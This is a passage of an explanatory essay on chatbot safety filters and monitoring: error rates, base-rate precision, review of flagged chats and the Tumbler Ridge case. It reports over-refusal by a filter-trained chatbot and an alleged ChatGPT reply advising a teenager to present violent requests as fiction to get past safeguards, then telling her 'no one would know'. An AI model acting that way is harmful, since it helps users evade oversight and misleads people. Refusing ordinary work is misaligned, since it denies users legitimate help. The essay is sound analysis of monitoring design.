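Llama Guard 4 wrongly flags harmless prompts less often than the other two well-known filters, but its low F1 suggests that it misses more harmful content. Qwen3Guard has the highest F1 but wrongly flags almost a quarter of the PHTest prompts. A provider that looked only at F1 would choose Qwen3Guard and might not find out about the false positives until users reported them. The 90.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard partly reflects the policy the testers gave it, and a provider with a more permissive policy might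 get a very different result.

### Blocking too much

Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.05% and the results of these tests come from very different conditions. Harmless requests that resemble weapons research are rare in ordinary traffic, but PHTest contains only harmless prompts that sound harmful. People talk to companion chatbots about sex, death, jealousy and revenge every day. A filter for those subjects would probably have a false positive rate well above Anthropic's, though still below the rates in tests built to provoke mistakes.

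HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe replies and missed 19.5% of harmful ones across six English test sets. Its error rates may be higher on other replies, because its developers used failures on these same tests to design extra training data. However, the tests also contain mistakes. Of 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, the developers attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements over policy.

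Providers also block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%, with the largest drop for everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

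The margin was easier to defend because the possible harm was a biological weapon and because a blocked user still got an answer from a less capable model. This reasoning doesn't apply to a filter for sad or sexual conversations, where one missed message usually does much less harm and a block can itself hurt the user.

A filter can also wrongly block more safe replies and miss more harmful ones in some languages than in others. Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual HaloGuard on the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, so differences in subject matter can't explain the gaps. In English it wrongly flagged 4.7% of safe replies and missed 4.6% of harmful ones. In Hindi the figures were 12.8% and 22.2%, and in Thai 10.0% and 12.0%.

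The evaluations of these filters give no comparable figures for dialects, sexual minorities, survivors of abuse or writers of fiction. OpenAI ran a standard social bias test on gpt-oss-safeguard, but it tested the model as a chatbot that answers questions, not as a filter that judges other people's messages. Still, there is good reason to suspect that filters make more mistakes with some groups than with others. A filter that reacts to "kill the lights" may well react to slang that uses violent words affectionately, or to a slur that gay friends use among themselves. It may also react to survivors and crime writers, whose subjects require alarming words.

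A provider could check this without reading anyone's chats. It could write the same message in standard English and in a dialect, or about a straight couple and a gay couple, and compare the scores. The pairs in HaloGuard's training data show that it is practical to produce such material in bulk.

### What to do after a flag

The filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) returns a verdict and the most likely category of harm, so the provider can choose a response to suit the category instead of refusing whenever something is flagged.

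A system trained only to satisfy its filter will refuse often, because refusing is simple and predictable. The Qwen team trained a small chatbot by rewarding it only for replies that Qwen3Guard rated safe. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the rate fell to 5.3%. One safety classifier still rated 98.1% of the replies safe, although a larger model rated only 86.5% safe. More careful answers can evidently replace most refusals, but with some loss of safety.

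The provider can instead have the chatbot rewrite the reply. The Qwen team demonstrated a system that detects unsafe text, goes back, and makes the chatbot try again. Like AI Dungeon's walls approach, this suits fiction because the story continues. But if the rewriting is invisible, users can't tell why the chatbot has changed, and someone using a companion chatbot may think it has turned cold. Hidden interventions can also damage trust. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made one of Fable 5's safeguards visible after criticism from users.

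When Anthropic blocks a Fable request, it now usually answers with a less capable model and tells the user about the switch. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses and they can edit their message. Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's knowledge, but not when a user is suicidal and needs the most capable model available. OpenAI's practice of routing distressed users to better-suited models is more sensible in that case.

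An offer of help, such as a crisis line, only briefly irritates a novelist. But someone who often talks about dark feelings may come to see it as a way of being sent away, so it works best alongside a proper reply. Ending the chat is the harshest response that stays within the conversation. It can be right when the exchange itself is the harm, as with sexual role-play about children. But when a person is in distress, ending the chat to stop a dangerous exchange also leaves them without a listener.

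Lenin and colleagues mention that a provider could also let the reply finish and send it for review, but that makes the filter part of a monitoring system. A provider can keep the harm from most mistakes small by matching the response to the filter's score. For example, the chatbot might answer more carefully at a score of 0.6, and the filter might block the reply only at 0.95.

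## Setting the threshold and measuring the errors

If a provider's chatbot answers more carefully at one score and its filter blocks at another, the provider has to choose both scores. The right choices depend on how rare the harm is and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

### Base rates and precision

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are actually harmful. If one in a million conversations contains a real threat of violence, a billion conversations would contain 1,000 threats. A classifier that catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations would flag 900 threats and about a million harmless conversations, because nearly all conversations are harmless. Its precision would be 900 out of about 1,000,900, or 0.09%. A reviewer who opened the flagged conversations at random would read about 1,100 harmless ones for every real threat.

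If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For very rare harms the precision is close to *b* × *r*/*f*, so the false positive rate matters far more than the recall. A classifier that caught every threat would raise the precision in the example only from 0.09% to 0.1%, while one that wrongly flagged a tenth as many harmless conversations would raise it to 0.9%. For half of the flags to be real, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless conversation in a million. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software.

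Better models haven't removed the problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check the references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are faulty, about 24 of every 25 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flags are fine. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that detects when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless case about 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, it gave 12 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts were for real attacks.

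The same study found that precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on the rarity of attacks. With the same classifier and threshold, a chatbot whose users write thrillers will therefore produce more false flags than one whose users write spreadsheet formulas.

False positives also add up for each user. If someone had one harmless chat every evening for a year, and the example classifier's mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. In practice, the classifier would falsely flag the crime writer many times and would not flag most other people at all.

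### A second check

A second classifier can reduce the number of false flags by checking the flagged conversations again. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 810 real threats and about 10,000 harmless conversations, a precision of 7.5%. A reviewer would read about 12 harmless conversations for every threat instead of 1,100.

This calculation assumes that the second check can clear the wrongly flagged conversations as easily as any others. It probably can't, because these million conversations are the ones that look most like threats, such as murder scenes, furious jokes about a boss and accounts of past abuse. A second classifier trained on similar examples will tend to misclassify the same ones. If it kept half of the false flags instead of 1%, about 500,000 harmless conversations would remain and the precision would be only 0.16%. In the study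 of hijacked agents, three different detectors all flagged the difficult harmless cases more often than the ordinary ones.

The correlation has a smaller benefit. The threats that the first check caught are likely to be blatant, so the second check may keep more than 90% of them. But it won't find any threat that the first check missed. A second check adds most when it has information that the first one lacked, such as the rest of the manuscript.

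### The cost of each mistake

Perfect precision isn't necessary, since it can be right to act on a danger that probably isn't real. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged conversation is harmful, C_false the cost of acting on a harmless one and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a harmful one. Doing nothing costs *p* × C_miss on average, and acting costs (1 − *p*) × C_false. Acting is better when

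*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of the rule and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so people using the rule have to compare one harm with another, but they don't have to put a price on a life.

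The rule also works backwards, from a chosen threshold to how bad each error is considered relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a provider that called the police only when it thought a threat was more likely real than not would be treating a wrongful police visit and a missed chance to prevent an attack as equally bad.

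C_miss should include only the harm that intervening would prevent, though it is easy to count the whole harm by mistake. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) discusses the medical version of the rule, in which the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H). H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient, and B is the difference that treatment makes to a sick one. Similarly, a helpline message prevents only some suicides, so C_miss should include only the part of the loss that the message would prevent.

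The table applies the rule to three responses, with made-up costs in arbitrary units.

| Response | Harm if the user is harmless | Good done if the danger is real | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Police visit | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |

The helpline message has a much lower threshold because a mistake does so little harm. Even if the message did only a tenth as much good, its threshold would still be below 5%. The ban has the highest threshold here because someone planning an attack can carry on without the chatbot, so a ban may prevent very little. A provider might have other reasons for a ban, such as refusing to assist. With different guesses, the police visit could easily have the highest threshold instead.

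The responses described in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* broadly follow this pattern. Users who express suicidal intent are referred to a helpline, while plans to harm others go to human reviewers and can lead to a ban.

The rule doesn't specify whose harm to count. A wrongly flagged user bears most of the harm of a false positive and may never find out about it, while a missed attack can bring the provider a lawsuit and bad publicity. A provider that considers only harm to itself will therefore probably set its threshold for reviewing or reporting users too low.

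### How common distress is

Signs of distress are probably more common than real threats of violence, which may be extremely rare. OpenAI published its first estimates of how often signs of distress occur in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
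| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figures aren't quite comparable, because the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* noted that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% meant at least 1.2 million people a week.

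OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and looked for matches in real traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change significantly. In a footnote, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But it doesn't report how many conversations it analysed or its detection system's error rates.

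Those error rates could change the picture a lot. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. If 0.1% of views are really of prohibited content and the labelling model wrongly labels just 0.1% of the rest, about half of everything it counts is an error. Their correction is

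true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose that OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning is an uncorrected count. If the system caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, the true share would be 0.06%. If it caught only 60% but wrongly flagged just 0.01%, the true share would be 0.23%. Either pair of error rates seems possible. Dobi and colleagues report that their false positives are usually borderline material and rarely innocuous. The same may be true of ChatGPT, in which case many of the users OpenAI wrongly counted were still unhappy.

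OpenAI hasn't updated these shares in its main posts on the subject since. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimates of distress, and OpenAI's May post on recognising context gives none either. By September OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users. With that many users, the old share for suicidal planning would mean at least 1.5 million people, but newer users may differ from earlier ones.

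Even with this uncertainty, suicidal planning is perhaps a thousand times as common as the threats in the example. At a base rate of 0.15%, a classifier with the same 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 57%, compared with 0.09% for the threats.

The base rate also changes what a score means, so using the same threshold for two kinds of harm can lead to very different decisions. Suppose a classifier was trained on examples of which half were harmful, and that a score of 0.99 on such a mix means a 99% chance of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. Elkan shows how to adjust this for a different base rate, provided that the harmful and harmless texts themselves look the same as before. Because half the training examples were harmful, we multiply the odds by the odds of harm in real use. For a kind of harm with a base rate of 0.15%, the 0.99 becomes a probability of about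 13%, well above the made-up threshold for a helpline message. For one with a base rate of one in a million, it becomes about 0.01%, too low for any response in the table.

### Finding what the classifier missed

A provider can estimate precision by checking the conversations its classifier flagged. False negatives are much harder to count, because missed threats are mixed in with all the harmless conversations that weren't flagged. The direct method is to read a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not.

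If a share *p* of conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones include no harmful conversation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a provider that reads *n* random conversations and finds none that are harmful can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that threats are rarer than one in a million, it would have to read three million private conversations without finding any. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. Three million is almost 280 times the number of conversations that the two checks in the example flagged.

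Even that wouldn't establish the classifier's miss rate. It missed 100 threats in a billion conversations, or one in ten million, and confirming a rate that low would take a sample of 30 million conversations. The task is much easier for suicidal planning, because at OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample of 20,000 weekly users would include about 30 cases. Someone would still have to read the chats of all 20,000 people, nearly all of whom had given no cause for concern.

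Pinterest reduces the number of items it has to label by sampling those with high risk scores more often, then giving each one less weight in the estimate. This works well if harmful items usually score high, but it helps least with threats that the classifier misses completely. If a provider read one in every 100,000 low-scoring conversations, a single threat found among them would count as 100,000 threats in the estimate. More likely, the provider would find none and learn little about how many it had missed.

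Pinterest also has a language model do the labelling, and uses people to check its accuracy. A chatbot provider could do the same with three million chats. OpenAI already uses AI judges to look for its chatbot's mistakes across millions of conversations. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless chat in 100,000, staff would have to read about 30 false alarms plus any real threats it found, a far smaller intrusion than reading all three million. But the estimate would leave out every threat the judge missed, and a judge built like the classifier may well miss the same ones. Asking users to volunteer their chats would protect privacy better, but people planning violence are unlikely to volunteer.

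### Synthetic tests and real incidents

Testers can avoid using real chats by writing dangerous conversations themselves and counting how many the system catches. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count in its headline, but two in 450 isn't a detection rate, because one alert could properly cover many prompts in the same conversation.

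OpenAI objected that the tests didn't reflect how the system works. The company said that alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have finished by then, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), citing Reuters. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. If alerts depend partly on a user's history, a scripted conversation on a new account is a poor imitation of how a troubled teenager would use the chatbot. But a real teenager may also open a new account during a crisis.

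Providers' own synthetic tests have a different bias. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the test cases come from situations its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. In May 2026 OpenAI reported 50% better performance on long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 16% better on those about harm to others. These results measure whether the chatbot replied safely, not what share of dangerous users monitoring would find.

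Real incidents show failures that testers might never think of. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her case shows more clearly than any test on an invented user could that a chatbot may be the only one to receive a warning. But an incident becomes known only when something terrible has happened and someone connects it with the chats, so incidents can't show how many people wrote similar things and recovered, or how often a mistaken alert would have made matters worse.

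A provider can also miss a whole category of conversations because it isn't looking for them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators didn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place because they were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company wasn't yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

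### Predicting violence from words

The classifier in the example had an easier task than a real one, because it only had to recognise a threat. Police and potential victims need to know whether the person will act. Threat assessment specialists, who judge whether a particular person is moving towards an attack, distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Many people who make threats never attack anyone, and some attackers never threaten their targets.

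In 2002, the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 American school attacks. In about four-fifths of them, at least one other person had known beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning the attack, but fewer than a fifth of the attackers had directly threatened their targets. An attacker could plausibly tell a chatbot, which is a reason to monitor conversations. But because the study looked only at attackers, it couldn't show how many other students had said similar things without attacking anyone. A provider needs that number to estimate the precision of a flag.

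Predictions of violence are unreliable even when professionals have much more information than a person's words. In 2012 the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed structured risk assessments of almost 25,000 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. When tools for predicting violence rated people as at risk, 41% of those people went on to be violent. Violence is far more common in these groups than among chatbot users, so if the same tools were used on the general public, a much smaller share of the people they flagged would go on to be violent.

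The security engineer Ross Anderson called it "entirely implausible" to catch violent criminals by scanning messages in bulk, according to Computer Weekly's *Proposals for scanning encrypted messages should be cut from Online Safety Bill*, which warned of up to a billion false alarms a day in Europe. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* says critics gave the same warning about PhotoDNA, a system for matching known abuse images, but the "false positive apocalypse has never materialized". That is a good reply for image matching, but it doesn't help with a sentence about a man waiting by a loading dock, whose writer may not yet know whether he will go.

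## Letting staff and contractors read flagged chats

A stranger may have to read a private conversation to find out whether a flagged sentence about a loading dock is part of a novel or a real plan.

### From a flag to a ban

Under the procedure OpenAI published in April 2026, the reviewer who receives a flag considers whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether the user may commit violence. The answers can differ. Someone who asks for help with a threatening letter has broken the rules even if he would never hurt anyone. A man who describes following his ex-wife home may be dangerous without having asked the chatbot for anything prohibited.

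The reviewer can dismiss the flag, lower its priority or pass it on for closer reading. OpenAI investigates a few cases with signs of serious real-world harm in depth, rating the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. With structured criteria, reviewers ask the same questions each time, so the result should depend less on who handles the case. But OpenAI doesn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't judge whether they are the right ones.

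If OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to cut off the user's access immediately. If the user appeals, OpenAI reviews the decision. It doesn't say whether a different person handles the appeal, or whether the user learns which passage caused the ban.

Reviewers also help decide whether to alert parents when a teenager with a linked account seems acutely distressed. Parents can't read the conversation, even though a reviewer the family has never met may do so. They receive only the information they need to support their child.

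OpenAI gives no figures for how many chats people read, how often they dismiss a flag or how many appeals succeed. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, the company counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024, including scammers and political influence operations. That number doesn't show how many harmless users' chats investigators read in the process.

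The most useful unpublished number is probably the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, because it shows roughly how many harmless people lose some privacy for each real case. OpenAI could publish it without revealing anything about a particular user. But a low dismissal rate can mean either that the classifier is accurate or that tired reviewers agree with whatever it flags. A provider could tell which by adding invented harmless chats to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers wrongly confirm.

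OpenAI also refers only to "trained personnel", which could mean employees or contractors. It doesn't mention telling users when a reviewer has read their chat and dismissed the flag. Those users have nothing to appeal and probably never find out that someone read their chat.

### Reading to improve the chatbot

People also read chats for reasons unrelated to flags. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Among other things, the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

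Those aims are partly related to safety, since several lawsuits blame an overly flattering version of ChatGPT for contributing to suicides. But a Project Lily contractor judges the chatbot, while a safety reviewer judges the user and may set off a ban or a call to the police. A safety reviewer has to read the chat that caused concern. Someone improving the chatbot can usually learn as much from a different chat, such as one a user volunteered or a tester invented. The case for reading people's chats without their clear agreement is therefore much weaker when the purpose is to improve the product.

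The same difference affects whether users can opt out. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations from personal accounts by default, but users can turn this off. Safety review would be almost useless with a similar setting, because anyone planning an attack could turn it off.

Few users are likely to make these distinctions. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably didn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media, Cox's publication, asked where it told users that people might read their chats. After the story came out, OpenAI pointed to a help page. Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models, but only for users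 who have turned on the relevant setting.

In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The number is plausible. If 300 contractors each reviewed 40 conversations a day, they would read three million in 250 working days.

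The case is at an early stage, and no trial has tested the two users' claims. A judge would have to decide whether they can represent everyone else. Part of OpenAI's defence may follow its response to the earlier reporting, when it said that it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a prompt but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Contractors also don't see usernames. None of this contradicts the claim that outsiders read the chats, so the dispute may depend largely on what users agreed to.

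Meta's contractors have seen identifying details too. TechRadar's *5 things businesses and users should remember when using AI chatbots* mentions reports that they sometimes saw unredacted health information, financial records and identifying data. The head of a company that sells redaction software wrote the column, so it isn't strong evidence by itself. But in August 2025 Business Insider had interviewed contractors who described seeing personal details in users' chats with Meta's AI. Meta replied that it deliberately limited the personal information contractors saw. The interviews are good evidence that contractors saw such details, but they don't show how often.

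### Limiting what reviewers see

OpenAI says that its safety reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. None of these promises shows how strict the protections are. A provider can protect users in several more specific ways, but some of them make it harder to judge a chat correctly.

Removing names makes it less likely that a reviewer will recognise a user or be able to look one up. OpenAI has a model called Privacy Filter for this, but Constantin notes that OpenAI warns it can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Even small error rates add up over a long conversation. If a filter removes 98% of identifying details and makes its mistakes independently, it has only a 67% chance of removing all of them from a chat with 20 such details (0.98²⁰). Other facts can also identify someone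 who never gives a name, such as being the only vet in a small village.

Project Lily's contractors also see a summary of the user's memories, the facts ChatGPT has stored about that person. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. It presumably helps contractors judge whether a reply suits the user, but it also restores some of the information the filter removed. The Taskup leak showed that a story can reveal a lot even without an account name.

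Names can be important evidence in a safety review. A threat against a real manager is more worrying than one against a fictional character like Macbeth, and a reviewer who sees only "[NAME]" can't tell which one is meant. Consistent labels, such as "Person 1" and "Person 2", would at least show whether the manager is the same person the user complained about days earlier. The software could also leave famous and fictional names in place. The provider can hide the user's own identity until someone decides to ban or report the account, since a reviewer rarely needs it before then.

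Showing reviewers only the flagged passage protects the rest of a long conversation, which may mention a diagnosis or an affair. But it can also lead to more wrongful bans, because the classifier picks the most alarming lines and a reviewer who sees nothing else gets a distorted picture of the user. Someone who writes "I could kill him" and, two messages later, "obviously I won't, he's my brother" is worse off if the reviewer sees only the first message.

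A sensible compromise is to reveal the chat in stages. The reviewer starts with the flagged passage and a few messages before and after it, and must record a reason before opening the full conversation or any other chats. The provider could let a reviewer dismiss a flag at the first stage but forbid a ban until someone has read enough to rule out fiction or a joke. Latitude's reviewers, by contrast, opened a player's other stories only when a flag looked right. If they were looking only for more violations, they could easily have overlooked evidence that the player was harmless.

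Even staged access fails when the important context is a pattern across months of chats. Software could search those chats and show the reviewer only the relevant parts, but the reviewer would then again depend on software to choose the evidence.

Logging every access discourages reviewers from looking up an ex-partner or a celebrity and helps the provider investigate if a chat leaks, although it doesn't hide anything from reviewers. It works only if someone checks the log for odd behaviour, such as a reviewer opening unassigned chats. Estonia goes further by letting patients see online who has opened their health records. A chatbot provider could do the same for chats, with a delay when an immediate notice might warn someone who is planning an attack. Keeping this information from users seems hard to justify just because some would be upset to learn that a stranger had read their chat.

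Requiring a second person's approval stops a curious employee from opening a chat alone. Microsoft already requires a manager's approval. The protection is weak if the manager approves hundreds of requests a day without looking at them. Waiting for approval can also delay an urgent case, so in an emergency the second person could check the decision afterwards. Two-person approval is probably most useful for larger intrusions, such as opening a user's whole history or revealing who the user is.

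Keeping the work in-house means fewer companies hold the text. The provider can train, supervise and dismiss its own employees directly, and it avoids a repeat of the Taskup leak. But in-house review costs more and makes it harder to cover many languages at night and at weekends. Employees can abuse their access too. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up information about critics of the Saudi government. In-house review therefore still needs access logs, and it still exposes chats to people the users didn't choose.

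### Whether anyone should read them

The main argument for having people read flagged chats is that software misjudges jokes, fiction and slang, and that a wrongful ban can hurt someone more than a confidential reading. In the earlier example of a billion conversations, about 810 real threats and 10,000 harmless conversations remained after two automated checks. Suppose each came from a different user, and that a reviewer correctly confirms 95% of the threats and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless conversations. The provider would then ban about 770 dangerous users and 200 harmless ones. If it instead banned everyone the software had flagged, it would ban all 10,000 harmless users.

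So human review would save 9,800 people from a wrongful ban, but strangers would read the chats of 10,000 harmless people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the user. Someone who has told the chatbot about being raped might prefer a ban to having a stranger read what they wrote, or might be desperate to keep using the chatbot because they have no one else to confide in.

A second reviewer could further reduce wrongful bans by reading only the 970 or so cases that the first had confirmed. If both reviewers had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, wrongful bans would fall from 200 to four, but the provider would also miss another 38 or so real threats. In practice the reduction in wrongful bans would be smaller, because a scene convincing enough to fool one reader may well fool another.

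Reviewers may also become less accurate when real threats are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a chat is a different task, but a reviewer who has dismissed dozens of fictional murder scenes may read the next one less carefully. Reviewers may also misread a dialect or a private joke, which is more likely when a provider hires them in another country to save money.

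A provider could let software issue bans and have a person read the conversation only if the user appeals, so that nobody reads a chat without permission. A banned user would then have to choose between keeping the chat private and trying to get the account back. This is attractive for minor violations, especially if the provider suspends the account instead of closing it. But people who are ashamed of what they wrote may not appeal, and Latitude's automatic bans show how badly this can go when the software is poor. It is also dangerous when someone else may be at risk, because a user planning an attack could accept the ban and go ahead with the attack.

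Better software weakens the case for having people read flagged chats. A language model can read a forty-page manuscript in full, and it may clear many flags before an employee sees them. A provider that uses a model this way should still have a person check some of its decisions, at least those that lead to a ban. It is hard to justify having anyone read a chat that leads only to a milder response, such as a helpline message or a more careful answer.

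The work can also harm reviewers. In January 2023 Time reported on workers in Kenya who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters through an outsourcing firm. All four workers it interviewed said the work had left mental scars. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. Those moderators had seen images and videos as well as text, and their diagnoses were part of a lawsuit, so the figures don't measure how common such injuries are among people who read chats. But safety reviewers spend their days reading conversations that software has flagged as disturbing. They can't talk to the person, and they may never learn what happened next.

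## Deciding when to tell the police

Banning a user does little to protect the people they already intend to hurt. If a reviewer thinks a threat may be real, the provider has to decide whether to tell the police, usually without knowing whether anyone else has noticed the danger. In June 2025 OpenAI had to make this decision about a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and did not report her.

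### Tumbler Ridge

In the spring of 2025 the teenager told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the chats from complaints that victims' families filed against OpenAI. ChatGPT allegedly replied that violent thoughts without any intention of acting on them were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them, but had not done so.

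In June OpenAI's monitoring flagged her account over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Some thought the chats pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it, though OpenAI did ban the account.

After the attack, OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold, a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". It wrote to Canadian officials on 26 February 2026 that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. The difference between "or" and "and" could decide a case like this one, because a credible plan to attack a school next year would meet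 the first standard but not the second. This may only be loose wording, but reviewers need to know which standard they are applying.

The two sides disagree about who made the decision and why. One bereaved family alleges that OpenAI's investigators twice recommended a referral and that the company refused both times, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation. British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in September 2026 and alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that the company was protecting its valuation or public image. No court has ruled on these allegations. A judge will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss the claims on 11 February 2027.

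After the ban, the teenager opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack, once her identity was public. People planning violence have good reason to present their requests as fiction, and the family alleges that ChatGPT advised her to do this so that its safeguards would let the requests through. The magazine Mother Jones had already reported such advice in September, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

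When she raised the possibility of a shooting at a shopping mall, ChatGPT also allegedly told her that it was not calling the police and added, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." But OpenAI's software scanned her chats, and its staff read some of them.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She injured more than two dozen other people before killing herself. According to the family's complaint, ChatGPT's last message to her came that day, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

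OpenAI accuses the families and the province of quoting selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company says in its motion that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90% after she complained about its newer, more careful versions. These figures suggest that the model's training often worked, but they do little to defend OpenAI's monitoring, which is supposed to detect patterns like 1,800 refusals to one person. Some of those refusals, though, may have concerned only explicit fiction.

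In its February letter, OpenAI said that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, planned direct contact with the Canadian authorities and was improving its detection of banned users who return. Altman apologised to the town in the spring for not reporting the banned account. But even the flexible criteria that OpenAI published in April require a risk that is both imminent and credible. On a literal reading, an account that worried staff eight months before an attack might again fail to meet them.

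### What a report in June could have changed

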